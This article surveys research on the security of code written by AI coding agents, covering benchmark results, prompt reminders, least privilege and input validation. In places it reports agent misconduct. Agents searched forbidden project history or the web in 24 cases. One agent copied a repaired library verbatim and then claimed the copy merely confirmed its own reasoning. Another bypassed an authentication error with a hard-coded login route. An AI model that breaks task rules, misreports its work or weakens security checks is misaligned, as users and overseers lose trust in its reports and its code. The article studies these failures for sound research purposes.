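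The League doesn't test whether agents obey a specific security requirement, but its prompt does forbid them from looking up the fix in the project's history or on the web, or recovering it by any other method. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 used the history or the web anyway in 24 confirmed cases. In another case, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the library inside the project's test environment and copied the relevant code character for character. It then wrote that the repaired copy had confirmed its own reasoning, but the session record contained no earlier draft. Recall from training is harder to call disobedience, since a model may be unable to distinguish a remembered solution from one it worked out.

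Experts who reviewed failed LSCBench attempts also found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the vulnerability. In League scores that include recall, models get credit for remembering the repaired version of well-known projects. A company's private code has no published fix to remember, so scores corrected for recall are the better guide to how agents would perform on it.

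### Copying the code next door

Existing code also influences what agents write. De Moura and colleagues found this even in single functions. In tasks that read YAML, a common format for configuration files, the Python prompts imported an unsafe loader, and 80% of the working solutions were insecure. In JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default, none of the working solutions were insecure.

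*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect directly by changing only the code surrounding each task. The study used 20 pairs of tasks built from five C and C++ projects. In each task, the agent fills in missing code at the site of a known memory flaw. The two versions of a task differ in whether similar code elsewhere in the project includes the necessary check.

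All five models, including the two newest, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the neighboring code was insecure. The share of solutions that compiled and survived the known attack fell by 25 to 49 percentage points, averaging 35.4. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Since that model nearly always wrote secure code when the neighboring code was secure, lack of ability can't explain most of its failures.

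The effect was smaller when the agent didn't need to read the other code. In 96 other tasks, agents wrote a new web application in a repository that already held unrelated ones. Compared with an empty repository, insecure existing applications lowered the joint pass rate by 3.4 points on average, and secure ones raised it by 4.4. Existing applications made little difference when their flaws could not occur in the new one, which suggests that agents copy particular patterns rather than becoming careless in general.

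Telling agents to follow the repository's structure and code style widened the gap between secure and insecure surrounding code in the C and C++ tasks to between 39 and 55 points. A warning about bugs in existing code, or a generic security reminder, narrowed the gap to between 11 and 32 points.

Sun and colleagues also questioned three of the agents about vulnerable C or C++ code they had written. When asked whether the code contained any bugs, the agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written it that way, their answer in 76.5% of cases was that they had followed similar code elsewhere. A model's explanation of its own behavior is weak evidence by itself, but this one is consistent with the controlled comparison.

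The agents rarely mentioned security flaws unprompted, even though they could recognize them. Claude Opus 5.5 mentioned the possible flaw in its closing message for 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions, and Claude Opus 5 did so for 5.9%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

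## What changes when the security requirement is stated

Sun and colleagues found that agents could often identify a flaw in their own code when asked about it, so telling agents to write secure code might prevent some of those flaws. Researchers test this by adding security instructions to the prompt and rerunning the same tasks. The instructions range from a single sentence to a statement of the exact weakness the hidden tests look for. For the invoice endpoint, the instructions might read as follows.

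| What the prompt adds | Invoice example | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Add an endpoint for downloading invoice files" | That security matters, which risks apply and how to prevent them |
| A generic reminder | "Follow security best practices" | Which risks apply and how to prevent them |
| A list of applicable requirements | Check ownership, validate input, limit database permissions and perhaps twenty other rules | How each rule applies to this endpoint |
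| The exact weakness | "A customer must not be able to read another customer's invoice" | How to write the check |

A prompt of the last kind is called an oracle reminder, because whoever writes it must already know what the hidden tests check.

### Three prompts for the same application

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write complete web backends. It has 392 tasks, one for each combination of 28 scenarios and 14 programming environments. The model receives a specification that lists the application's addresses and what each one accepts and returns. The benchmark then starts the finished application in a container, runs functional tests and attacks it. The security tests cover 13 types of weakness, with one to four tests per scenario.

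The benchmark's public leaderboard gives results for three prompts. One doesn't mention security, one asks the model to follow security best practices, and one names the scenario's weaknesses and gives specific instructions for avoiding them. Vero and colleagues call the third prompt unrealistic, since developers can rarely anticipate every weakness. They include it to estimate "the upper bound on the achievable security performance solely through prompting".

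Farinha lists the published results for Claude Opus 4.5. The last column follows from the other two.

| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share among correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| Generic reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Oracle reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

The generic reminder raised the joint rate by 10 percentage points and lowered the functional rate by 1.5. Naming the exact weaknesses raised the joint rate by only another 2.5 points and lowered the functional rate by a further 3.8. So about four-fifths of the total gain in the joint rate came from the generic reminder, which a developer can write without knowing anything about security.

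The same model wrote more secure applications once the prompt asked for them, which supports Farinha's idea of a specification failure. But even with the oracle reminder, 12% of the tasks ended with a working application that an exploit could break.

### What one sentence does

The effect can be larger on the newest agents. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence about security to the LSCBench prompts, the joint pass rate rose by 15 to 21 points for three of the four models, while the functional rate barely changed. These are large gains, since no agent had exceeded 25.1% without the sentence, but most tasks still ended without secure, working code. One reason may be that a general sentence about security doesn't specify a missing policy, such as which folder LocalAI may read from.

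An experiment with older models found a much smaller improvement. *Broken by Default* (2026) reran 50 coding prompts on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a system prompt that asked for security best practices and protection against integer overflow. The average share of vulnerable programs fell from 64.8% to 60.8%. The share fell by 8 points for GPT-4o and rose by 2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, but with 50 prompts a 2-point change is a single program. Flaws in memory allocation were essentially unchanged. Its tasks and method of finding flaws also differ from LSCBench's, so we can't attribute the whole difference in results to newer models.

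Reminders can also change what an agent does while it works. In *When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt*, Kozak, Zilouchian Moghaddam and Sivaraman (2025) ran OpenHands with five models on 93 software setup tasks. They looked for insecure steps, such as putting a password in a command or giving every user full control of a file. They then tested whether the agent would replace those steps with secure ones after a reminder or an explanation of the specific problem.

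A reminder at the start of the session fixed 64.5% of the insecure steps on average, and the specific explanation fixed 70.1%. The fix rate varied much more between models than between messages. GPT-4.1 fixed at least 95% of its insecure steps with any of the messages, while Claude 4 Sonnet fixed about half. Some steps might have come out secure on a second try without a message, so these rates probably overstate the effect of the messages.

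In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) studied applications that agents had written almost entirely by themselves. Asking for production-ready software was among the most effective remedies they tested, but it did not eliminate the vulnerabilities.

### Feature requests in real projects

BaxBench applications start from an empty folder. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for existing Python projects. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the reference solution edits 175 lines.

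Each task began as a vulnerability that a project's developers had fixed. Zhao and colleagues started from about 20,000 such fixes and kept about 450 from suitable Python projects in which the fix had also changed the project's tests. They then built the tasks mostly with agents:

1. An agent took the version from just before the fix and deleted the feature that contained the flaw.
2. A second agent wrote a request to build the missing feature, under instructions not to mention security.
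3. A third agent compared the repaired code with the request line by line. If the repaired code did something that the request didn't call for or imply, the process started again with a larger deletion.
4. The researchers checked the tests against the vulnerable and repaired versions, as Wu and colleagues did for LSCBench, and also made sure that the version without the feature failed.

This left 200 tasks. Five software engineers then checked whether the security tests would accept secure solutions other than the original developer's. They found that 6.5% of the tests were tied to the original code and that another 44% might reject some unusual but secure solutions. They revised these tests where they could, and 186 tasks remained.

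Zhao and colleagues ran three harnesses with four models each. The joint pass rates ranged from 3.8% to 12.9%. SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest functional pass rate, 57.0%, and a joint rate of 11.8%.

The prompt for every one of these agents included an instruction to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". The paper's abstract gives the 11.8% figure without mentioning this instruction, so a reader can easily mistake it for the result of prompts that didn't mention security. Zhao and colleagues report no run without the instruction, so SusVibes can't show how much it helped.

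A generic reminder to follow "best security practices" leaves the agent to think of specific risks, such as attacks that exploit response times. In one failure, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular web framework. The agent's code returned immediately if an account had no usable password, while the original developers' version runs a dummy check so that the response takes about the same time. Without the dummy check, an attacker can use response times to find out which usernames exist.

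Newer agents find more of these requirements on their own. Claude Fable 5.1 attempted largely the same tasks, with a similar reminder, for the Agent Security League. In one task, it had to restore a page that shows the error log of Home Assistant, a home automation program. Compagna reports that the agent read the web server's code before editing anything and concluded that "static paths bypass the view auth check". It then served the log through a page that requires a login.

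### Naming the risk in SusVibes

Zhao and colleagues also tested two stronger prompts with SWE-agent and Claude 4 Sonnet, each of which added to the generic reminder. With the self-selection prompt, the agent received a list of all 79 weakness types in the benchmark and had to choose the most relevant ones before writing any code. The oracle prompt named the weakness that the task tested.

| Prompt | Functional pass rate | Joint pass rate | Secure share among correct |
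|---|---|---|---|
| Generic reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Self-selection | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Oracle reminder | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The agent had difficulty choosing the risks. It selected 7.2 weakness types per task on average, although a task usually tested only one. Its selections still included only 67% of the tested weaknesses for solutions that turned out secure, and 56% for solutions that worked but were insecure.

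Zhao and colleagues broke down the totals with a transition matrix, a table that tracks how each task's outcome changed. The rows are the outcomes with the generic reminder (broken, working but insecure, or working and secure), and the columns are the same three outcomes with self-selection. Each cell gives the share of all tasks with that pair of outcomes, so tasks that went from insecure to secure are counted separately from those that went from secure to broken. The change in the joint rate is the share of tasks that became both working and secure minus the share that stopped being both.

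Some insecure solutions became secure, but some solutions that had been working and secure broke. The net gain was 2.7 points, or five of the 186 tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent became better at recognizing and preventing risks but may have focused on security so much that it neglected features and edge cases.

Some of this movement is probably chance, because the agent attempted each task only once per prompt. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) repeated some of the original experiments on an earlier, 200-task version of SusVibes. In the repeat, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a functional rate of 55.0% and a joint rate of 7.5%, compared with the 61.0% and 10.5% that Zhao and colleagues had reported. Those gaps are about as large as the differences between the prompts, so SusVibes is weak evidence for both the security gain and the functional loss.

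### Requirements delivered while the agent writes

A developer can't normally write an oracle reminder, but a company can give its agents a list of security rules. Farinha tested this with rules from a security manual he wrote. The agent could look them up on a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The server matched words in the task to topics such as input validation and returned the requirements that seemed to apply. It received the task but not the hidden tests, and it returned no code.

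The first experiment used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 on 59 Python tasks, a random third of those in DualGauge, the benchmark by Patir and colleagues. A language-model judge scored most of the tests.

| Tasks passing | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| All security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| All functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

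When the security requirement was stated, the share of tasks that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. That increase is too large to attribute to chance, but it includes programs that don't work. The number of tasks that passed every security test rose by 20, while the number that also passed every functional test rose by only six. Farinha had chosen the second number in advance as his main measure, and its increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.109). Among programs that passed every functional test, the secure share rose from 12 of 25 to 18 of 20.

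Some weaknesses almost disappeared when the requirements were stated. The code passed 30 of 34 path traversal tests, up from 16 without them, and all nine log injection tests, up from none. Nearly every model that de Moura and colleagues tested had written code vulnerable to log injection, so this weakness looks like a specification failure that a stated requirement can fix.

Farinha then ran the 28 BaxBench scenarios. In one run, a separate agent collected the requirements and added them to the prompt, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single call, using the Python framework FastAPI. In two other runs, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 looked up the requirements itself and wrote the applications in FastAPI and in Flask, another Python framework. Each cell shows how many of the 28 applications worked, followed by how many were also secure.

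| Run | No reminder | Requirements | Oracle reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, FastAPI | 26, 17 | 21, 18 | 27, 23 |
| Agent, FastAPI | 23, 16 | 18, 15 | 22, 20 |
| Agent, Flask | 24, 18 | 19, 16 | 18, 15 |

In the single-call run, 17 of 26 working applications were secure without the requirements, and 18 of 21 were secure with them. The secure share rose from 65% to 86%, about the same as with the oracle reminder, but the number of applications that were both working and secure rose by only one, because six scenarios improved and five got worse. In both agent runs, that number fell slightly.

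The requirements also made security harder to assess. Ten of the 28 single-call applications did not complete all the security tests, compared with five without the requirements, because the applications rejected input that the exploits needed.

A list of security requirements can help only with the weaknesses it covers. In one scenario, an attacker could tie up the server with a malicious search pattern. The list for this scenario had 41 requirements, but none addressed how much processing a search pattern could require, and the application failed the test. With the oracle reminder, which named this weakness, the application passed.

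Farinha also searched the code for signs that the model had followed the requirements, whether or not a test covered them. Of the 28 single-call applications, 25 limited the length of input fields and 16 limited the rate of requests or the use of resources. Without the requirements, no application did either of these. Comments in the code often cited requirements by number. For 15 requirements that each correspond to a single safeguard, 95% of the citations were in files that contained the safeguard. But a text search doesn't show whether a safeguard works, and counting citations leaves out any requirement that the model neither followed nor mentioned.

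The study is small, and each experiment used one model to write the code and one attempt per task. Farinha estimated that 28 scenarios gave only about a 14% chance of detecting a joint gain as large as the published one for the oracle reminder. No outside expert reviewed the requirements, and he did not check whether the server picked the right ones. He had also adjusted his instructions to the agent during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. In most DualGauge sessions, the server's answer was so long that Claude Code saved it to a file and the agent read only part of it.

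### A real cost or overly narrow tests

In all three BaxBench runs, five fewer applications worked when the security requirements were stated than when they were not. Either trying to make the software secure broke some applications, or the tests rejected applications that a developer would have accepted.

In the single-call run, six applications failed with the requirements that had worked without them. Four failed because the code was stricter than the tests expected:

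- one refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied
- one required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1"
- one rejected a request that did not declare its content type
- one was the login service that rejected an unknown field

The other two contained ordinary errors: the validator that rejected every valid expression, and the use of a library that was not installed.

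Few developers would object to an application that rejects the password "pass1", but the other strict choices might cause trouble outside a test. If an application won't start with the key it was given, someone has to fix the problem, although that may take only a minute. An application that rejects requests without a content type could break existing programs that rely on it.

To see how much the test values mattered, Farinha reran the code from the two agent runs with longer passwords, a longer secret key and card numbers that pass the standard checksum. He used an updated version of the benchmark, which slightly changed the starting counts. On FastAPI, the number of applications that were both working and secure rose from 16 to 20 with the requirements and stayed at 17 without them. On Flask, it rose from 17 to 19 with the requirements and stayed at 19 without them. The original test values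 had therefore hidden some of the benefit of stating the requirements. But he chose the new values after seeing the failures, and the difference between stating and omitting the requirements is not statistically significant on either framework.

The DualGauge failures had more varied causes. Of the 23 tasks that newly passed every security test, 17 failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed seven of these failures to code that enforced a security rule the test did not allow for, four to tests that required details missing from the task description, four to problems running the code, and two to programming errors. He made these judgments alone, and some of the causes are only probable.

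Strict code can also restrict legitimate use without failing a test. One task asked for a function that calculates Fibonacci numbers and guards against infinite loops. Given the requirements, the model wrote code that rejected any position above 100,000. This prevents an attacker from tying up the program with an enormous number. The version written without the requirements ran on such a number for 60 seconds, until the benchmark stopped it. The judge passed both versions, but the model chose the limit itself, and a user who needs the 100,001st Fibonacci number gets an error.

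Studies with other prompts also find some loss of functionality. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) tested a method called BRACE, which gives a model guidance on the risks of its particular task. It improved security on BaxBench but modestly reduced functionality. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (2026) found that security prompts helped least when an explicit functional requirement conflicted with secure practice. The BaxBench applications that became unreachable in Lunghi and colleagues' experiment are an example of such a conflict, because the models followed a security warning instead of the task's instructions.

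The functional loss in SusVibes is harder to attribute to invented test values, because the functional tests, an average of 67 per task, come from the projects themselves. But the engineers who reviewed the benchmark checked only the security tests, so some functional tests may still require details that the request didn't include.

Security and functionality don't inherently conflict in SusVibes, since the developers' repaired code passes both the security and functional tests for every task. *SecureVibe* (2026) trained a model on security planning, coding and testing, which made its code more secure and raised its functional pass rate on SusVibes by 13.6 points. When a security prompt lowers functional scores on these tasks, a likely explanation is that the model struggles to meet all the requirements at once. Constraints unrelated to security can lower functional scores too.

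### Why SusVibes and Farinha's experiment differ

Zhao and colleagues conclude that security hints don't reliably close the gap between working and secure code, but Farinha finds that stating the requirements appears to make code more secure. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared and measured.

The SusVibes baseline included a generic security reminder, while Farinha's did not mention security. In the published BaxBench results for Claude Opus 4.5, the joint rate with the oracle reminder was 12.5 points higher than with no reminder, but only 2.5 points higher than with the generic reminder. SusVibes also compared the oracle reminder with a generic one and found a gain of 3.3 points, roughly the same as on BaxBench.

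The headline figures also measure different things. Farinha's 78.0% includes every program that passed the security tests, even broken ones, while his 86% covers only working applications. The SusVibes figures of 11.8% to 15.1% are the share of all tasks that produced a working and secure program. By that measure, Farinha found no significant improvement either.

Some of the difference is probably real. The secure share among correct solutions rose by only 6 points with the oracle reminder in SusVibes, compared with 20 points in Farinha's single-call run. There are several likely reasons:

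- The SusVibes oracle reminder only told the agent to pay attention to a weakness from the CWE catalogue. The BaxBench version gave specific instructions. In the Django task, knowing that timing was the risk would still have left the agent to find where the code revealed something through its timing.
- SusVibes tasks require changes to large existing projects. Even with the generic reminder, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet had a joint rate of 15.4% when the reference solution changed one file and 3.0% when it changed more than two.
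- The SusVibes prompt comparison used Claude 4 Sonnet, the model that responded least to reminders and feedback in the study by Kozak and colleagues. Farinha used newer models.

The relevance of the guidance may also matter. In the BRACE study, a small model, Qwen3-8B, wrote safe C++ code 94.4% of the time with guidance chosen for the task and 14.1% of the time with guidance about randomly chosen weaknesses. In Java, the figures were 95.8% and 66.9%. In the self-selection runs of SusVibes, most of the weaknesses the agent chose were unrelated to the one being tested, which may have reduced the benefit.

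Neither study shows how often an agent dropped a requirement it could have met. When an agent fails despite having received its requirements, Farinha attributes the failure to the model's ability, gaps in the list of requirements or faulty tests. He has no category for an agent that knew a requirement and could have met it but took a shortcut. With one attempt per task, such a case looks the same as a lack of ability.

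## Authentication, least privilege and input validation compared

Most of the scores so far combine many kinds of flaw, which hides large differences between requirements. In the invoice example, the owner check falls under authorization, the restricted database account under least privilege, and the file-name check under input validation.

Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly deployed web applications built with Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates applications from descriptions, and confirmed 1,186 flaws. Broken access control, which includes missing ownership checks, affected 64% of the applications, injection affected 54%, and authentication failures affected 51.5%. They attributed 55.5% of the flaws to security rules that the user did not state. However, they inferred this from the code, its comments and its history, so a rule that a user typed only into a chat would look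 unstated.

### Authentication and authorization

In a correct login, the server checks the submitted password against a stored hash, a scrambled form that is hard to turn back into the password. The server then issues a token and checks it on every later request that requires a login. Libraries implement most of these steps, but the agent has to apply the token check at every protected entry point.

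The quick substitute skips part of this. One of the audited applications had a login that, simplified and translated into Python, amounts to this:

```python
user = find_user(email)
# TODO: check the password
start_session(user)
```

In one application, anyone who knows a customer's email address can log in as that customer. In another, the agent got around an authentication error by adding a second login route with hard-coded credentials. In a third, it required an API key on new routes but left 11 older ones open.

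Authorization is harder to copy from elsewhere because the right check depends on the application's own policy. A library can establish that a request comes from customer 17, but the application's policy determines whether customer 17, support staff or the customer's accountant may read invoice 1042.

Even a detailed specification can leave the access policy undefined. Ong and Vikati (2026), in *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, had agents build a web application for managing data-processing jobs. One prompt said users should see only their own jobs. A later prompt asked for a way to share a job by adding someone's email address to a list, but didn't say whether that person could then open the job.

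Ong and Vikati ran 12 sessions in which Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each built the application three times with FastAPI and three times with Next.js, a JavaScript framework. Of their 33 tests, 25 covered requirements stated in the prompts, such as refusing requests without a token and keeping ordinary users out of the admin pages. None of the failures they list for FastAPI involves an access rule. With Next.js, the admin restriction worked in some runs and failed in others, but it is hard to tell whether an agent left out the admin rule or just wrote software that didn't work. They marked all six Next.js applications as failing functionally, and each prompt built on the previous ones, so a broken login could have caused later failures.

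Complex access rules seem to cause trouble even when the prompt explains them. Tenzai, a security startup, gave Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin identical prompts for three web applications, which Digital Today describes as a shop, a forum and a file-sharing site. The prompts specified the functions but gave no security guidelines. In its summary of a talk for AppSec Day Israel (2026), Tenzai reports 70 vulnerabilities in the 15 applications; SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested* reports 69. Tenzai says the agents handled basic authorization reasonably well but struggled as the rules became more complex, "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts", so at least some of these failures involved stated requirements. The summary includes neither the prompts nor a failure rate for authorization, so we can't tell whether the agents left out the rules or were unable to implement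 them.

DryRun Security, which sells a code scanner, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a family allergy tracker and a browser racing game, with no security guidance in the prompts. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes*, 26 of the agents' 30 pull requests (proposed code changes) contained at least one vulnerability. All three agents left access control gaps in both applications, mainly by allowing sensitive or destructive operations without a login. In the game, each agent wrote a correct login check for ordinary web requests but didn't apply it to the WebSocket, a connection that stays open for live play.

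Both firms have a commercial interest in finding flaws, and both used their own products to look for them. Tenzai also used other scanners and had people verify every finding. The article on DryRun's test mentions no human verification.

### Least privilege

To follow least privilege, an agent has to work out which operations each part of the software performs on which data, then grant only those. In Amazon's cloud, AWS, a policy lists the permitted actions and the resources they apply to. Suppose the invoice files are in S3, Amazon's storage service. Here are a narrow rule and a quick substitute:

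```json
{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:GetObject",
 "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoice-files/*"}

{"Effect": "Allow", "Action": "s3:*", "Resource": "*"}
```

The first lets the endpoint read invoice files. The second uses wildcards (asterisks) to allow every S3 operation, including deletion, on everything the company stores there.

Let *R* be the set of permissions the software needs and *G* the set it has. As far as permissions are concerned, the features work whenever

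$$R \subseteq G$$

The software never uses the excess permissions (those in *G* but not in *R*), so no feature test can fail because of them. A policy that is too narrow causes an error the first time the software needs the missing permission. An agent that adjusts permissions until the tests pass therefore gets feedback that leads it to widen a policy, but none that leads it to narrow one.

Human developers face the same incentive, and many grant far too many permissions. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) found excess permissions in 47.7% of 789 open-source applications for AWS Lambda, a service that runs individual functions on demand. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. Wildcards greatly raise the average number granted, since `s3:*` alone grants 106 actions.

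Policies without wildcards can also be too broad. In one task-management application, five functions shared a policy with six database permissions, although each function needed only one. An attacker who took over the function that lists tasks could have used it to delete them.

This is a rough human baseline because the study collected its projects in October 2025 and didn't separate human-written code from AI-written code, though people probably wrote most of it. The study also can't show whether agents do better. Testing that would require having agents write policies for the same applications.

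In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) tested whether models can write a precise policy at all. They had models explain 587 AWS policies in words and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. A program then searched for any request that only one of the two versions allowed. Unlike a feature test, this comparison detects excess permissions.

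All but one of the reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, rebuilt 86.4% to 93.7% of the policies correctly. The other, a Claude model, rebuilt 36.0%. Models without reasoning rebuilt 15.4% to 45.8%. The models also had to judge whether the original policies would allow particular requests. The reasoning models were right only 59.1% to 67.9% of the time, when guessing would have given about 50%.

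These errors look more like capability failures than dropped requirements, because the model had a full description and no competing goal. But some explanations may have left out a condition, and then the model was rebuilding the policy from an incomplete specification. A small change in a pattern can broaden access. In the paper's example, a policy covers everything matching `project-*` when the developer meant only `project-data/*`.

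### Warnings in place of secure scripts

Asking for security in general terms may produce more warnings than fixes. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (Firouzi, Bhatt and Ghafari, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on infrastructure as code (scripts that set up servers and other systems). Both models are now old, and the study tested them as chatbots, not as coding agents. High failure rates were to be expected because the 89 requests, based on insecure scripts from GitHub, deliberately steered the models toward insecure code, for example by asking for an outdated encryption method.

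The researchers made each request once as written and once with the word "secure" added. The figures marked "about" are what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.

| Outcome | ChatGPT, as written | ChatGPT, "secure" | Gemini, as written | Gemini, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure, no warning | 75% | 44% | 56% | 34% |
| Insecure, with a warning | 17% | about 39% | 37% | about 58% |
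| Secure | 7% | 17% | 7% | 8% |

Insecure scripts without a warning became much less common, but most were replaced by insecure scripts with a warning. The number of secure scripts Gemini produced barely rose. A warning helps a developer who reads it, but the script still doesn't meet the requirement.

Deng and colleagues reran 70 of the tasks in which agents had introduced a flaw, using the newer GPT-5.6 models, and the flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those 434, the agent acknowledged the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix.

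Only one of the nine weaknesses covered by the infrastructure study, "admin by default", concerns least privilege, and the study doesn't report separate results for it in generated scripts. In one example, the user asked for secure code to start two services, and ChatGPT ran every step with full administrator rights and didn't mention it.

The models also had trouble recognizing excess privileges in existing code. When Firouzi and colleagues gave ChatGPT step-by-step instructions for reviewing snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, its overall detection rate rose from 80% to 88%. But ChatGPT detected "admin by default" in 7 of 19 snippets, down from 12 without the instructions.

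Missing information may be part of the problem. Li, Grella and colleagues (2025) note in *GENSIAC* that many weaknesses in infrastructure scripts can't be fixed without more information from the user. A model that writes a setup script without seeing the application has to guess which permissions the application needs. A coding agent can read the application's code, so results from chatbots may understate what agents can do.

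### Input validation

Some input validation checks are the same in every application, while others depend on what the application does. Defenses against injection, where a program runs a user's input as a command, are mostly the same in every application.

```python
# Works the same way in any application
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))

# Depends on the rules of this shop
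if quantity < 1:
    raise ValueError("quantity must be at least 1")
```

The database call is a parameterized query, which sends the order number separately from the command so that the database never runs it as code. The quick substitute inserts the number directly into the command text. For the quantity, the quick substitute is to skip the check or run it only in the browser, where the user can bypass it.

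Tenzai's results fit this distinction. None of the 15 applications had exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaws (the latter let a web page run code an attacker entered). According to the AppSec Day Israel summary, the agents consistently used parameterized queries. They often didn't clean up text before displaying it, but their frameworks kept that text from running as code.

The agents did worse when they had to infer the rule. All five wrote a feature open to server-side request forgery, which let attackers make the server send requests to any address. SecurityWeek also reports that four of the five allowed orders for a negative quantity, which the prompts hadn't ruled out, and three allowed products with a negative price. In DryRun's test, all three agents wrote a racing game that accepted whatever scores and balances the player's browser sent.

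In LSCBench, too, agents did much better on command injection than on server-side request forgery, although they still failed most of the injection tasks. The applications that Deng and colleagues audited had more injection flaws (199) than authentication flaws (176). One application inserted data from an outside service into a web page without escaping it, so a browser could run that data as code. The counts show that Tenzai's clean result doesn't hold for deployed applications in general. They don't show how often agents get injection defenses right, since an application with one unsafe query among a hundred still counts as affected.

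Agents may skip even a well-known fix if the feature works without it. An agent may use a parameterized query just because it is a normal way to write a database call. Removing line breaks from log entries takes an extra step, and nearly every model de Moura and colleagues tested skipped it.

Stating a validation rule often helps, as it did on the path traversal tests in Farinha's experiment, but agents still break some explicit rules. Ong and Vikati told the agents to accept only .csv and .json files. Claude Code built an upload feature that accepted .exe files in two of its three Next.js sessions.

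Another apparent violation is less clear. The prompt set a maximum of 100 search results per page, and Ong and Vikati report that neither agent's FastAPI application reduced larger requests to 100. They don't say whether the applications returned too many results or refused the request. A refusal would arguably comply with the prompt, so the test may have penalized code for enforcing the limit strictly.

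The agents blocked path traversal in all 12 sessions, although the prompts never mentioned it. One possible reason is that the prompts required the job's ID in the name of each stored file. If an application builds the name itself, users have less opportunity to supply a malicious one.

### What makes a requirement easier to keep

Agents meet a requirement more reliably when the framework provides a standard way to do so. With FastAPI, Claude Code passed 24 of the 25 tests of stated requirements (96%) in every session, and Codex passed 23 (92%). With Next.js, the same prompts produced scores from 56% to 92%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the gap to six tests where FastAPI's built-in components handle what is being tested. For example, Next.js has no built-in handling for the kind of file upload tested, so the agents had to write more of that code themselves.

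It also helps if the software visibly fails when a requirement isn't met. Ordinary logins work just as well without login rate limiting, which stops someone from trying thousands of passwords. None of the prompts in the three application tests appear to have asked for it. It was missing from all 12 of Ong and Vikati's sessions, and Tenzai also found it missing in its test. In DryRun's test, every codebase contained code for rate limiting, but Help Net Security reports that no agent had connected it to the application.

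A developer can sometimes write a requirement so that breaking it causes a visible failure. Applications sign login tokens with a secret key, and anyone who knows the key can forge a token. In DryRun's racing game, all three agents hard-coded a fallback key in case nobody set one. Ong and Vikati's prompts told the agents to read the key from the environment and stop the application at startup if it was missing. Their scanners found no hard-coded secrets in any of the 12 sessions. The two tests differed in other ways, but a missing key is much easier to notice when the application won't start.

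Precise wording matters too, especially for permissions. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) gave GPT-4 two descriptions of each of 47 AWS policies, one in loose, ordinary English and the other a structured list of who could do what to which resource. Most of the policies generated from the loose descriptions allowed some requests that the original refused and refused others that it allowed. The paper found that vague descriptions had led to overly broad policies. With the structured descriptions, GPT-4 wrote more precise policies in most cases.

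Adding technical detail to a prompt doesn't necessarily make its security requirements more precise. When Deng and colleagues reran their 70 tasks with a short, non-expert prompt, the original flaw came back in 25.7% of runs. Asking for production-ready code lowered the rate to 11.0%, but a longer prompt with detailed technical instructions raised it to 45.7%. The researchers observed that agents followed the detailed prompt more literally, which left the agents less room to use their own judgment about security. None of the prompts named the security rule the agent was supposed to follow.

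## Many requirements at once and standing rules in repositories

Software requests usually include more than one requirement. Besides security, a team may specify which database to use, how to organize the code, which files to leave alone and which tests to run. These rules may appear in the request, a context file or other project documents. When many rules apply, an agent can follow them all or deliver working software without managing both.

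### One application with more and more rules

In *Constraint decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) tested how adding more rules about an application's structure affects what agents build. Every task was to build the server side of the same publishing application from an empty folder. A specification of about 500 lines defined 19 operations, such as posting a comment or updating an article, and the researchers ran the same 291 checks on every finished application.

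The prompt always named one of eight web frameworks, four in Python and four in JavaScript. It then added up to three kinds of rule:

- **Architecture:** split the code into four layers, each in its own folder and each using only the layer below it.
- **Database:** store the data in SQLite or, in other tasks, in PostgreSQL.
- **Data mapping:** reach the database through a named object-relational mapper (ORM), a library that converts between database rows and objects in the program.

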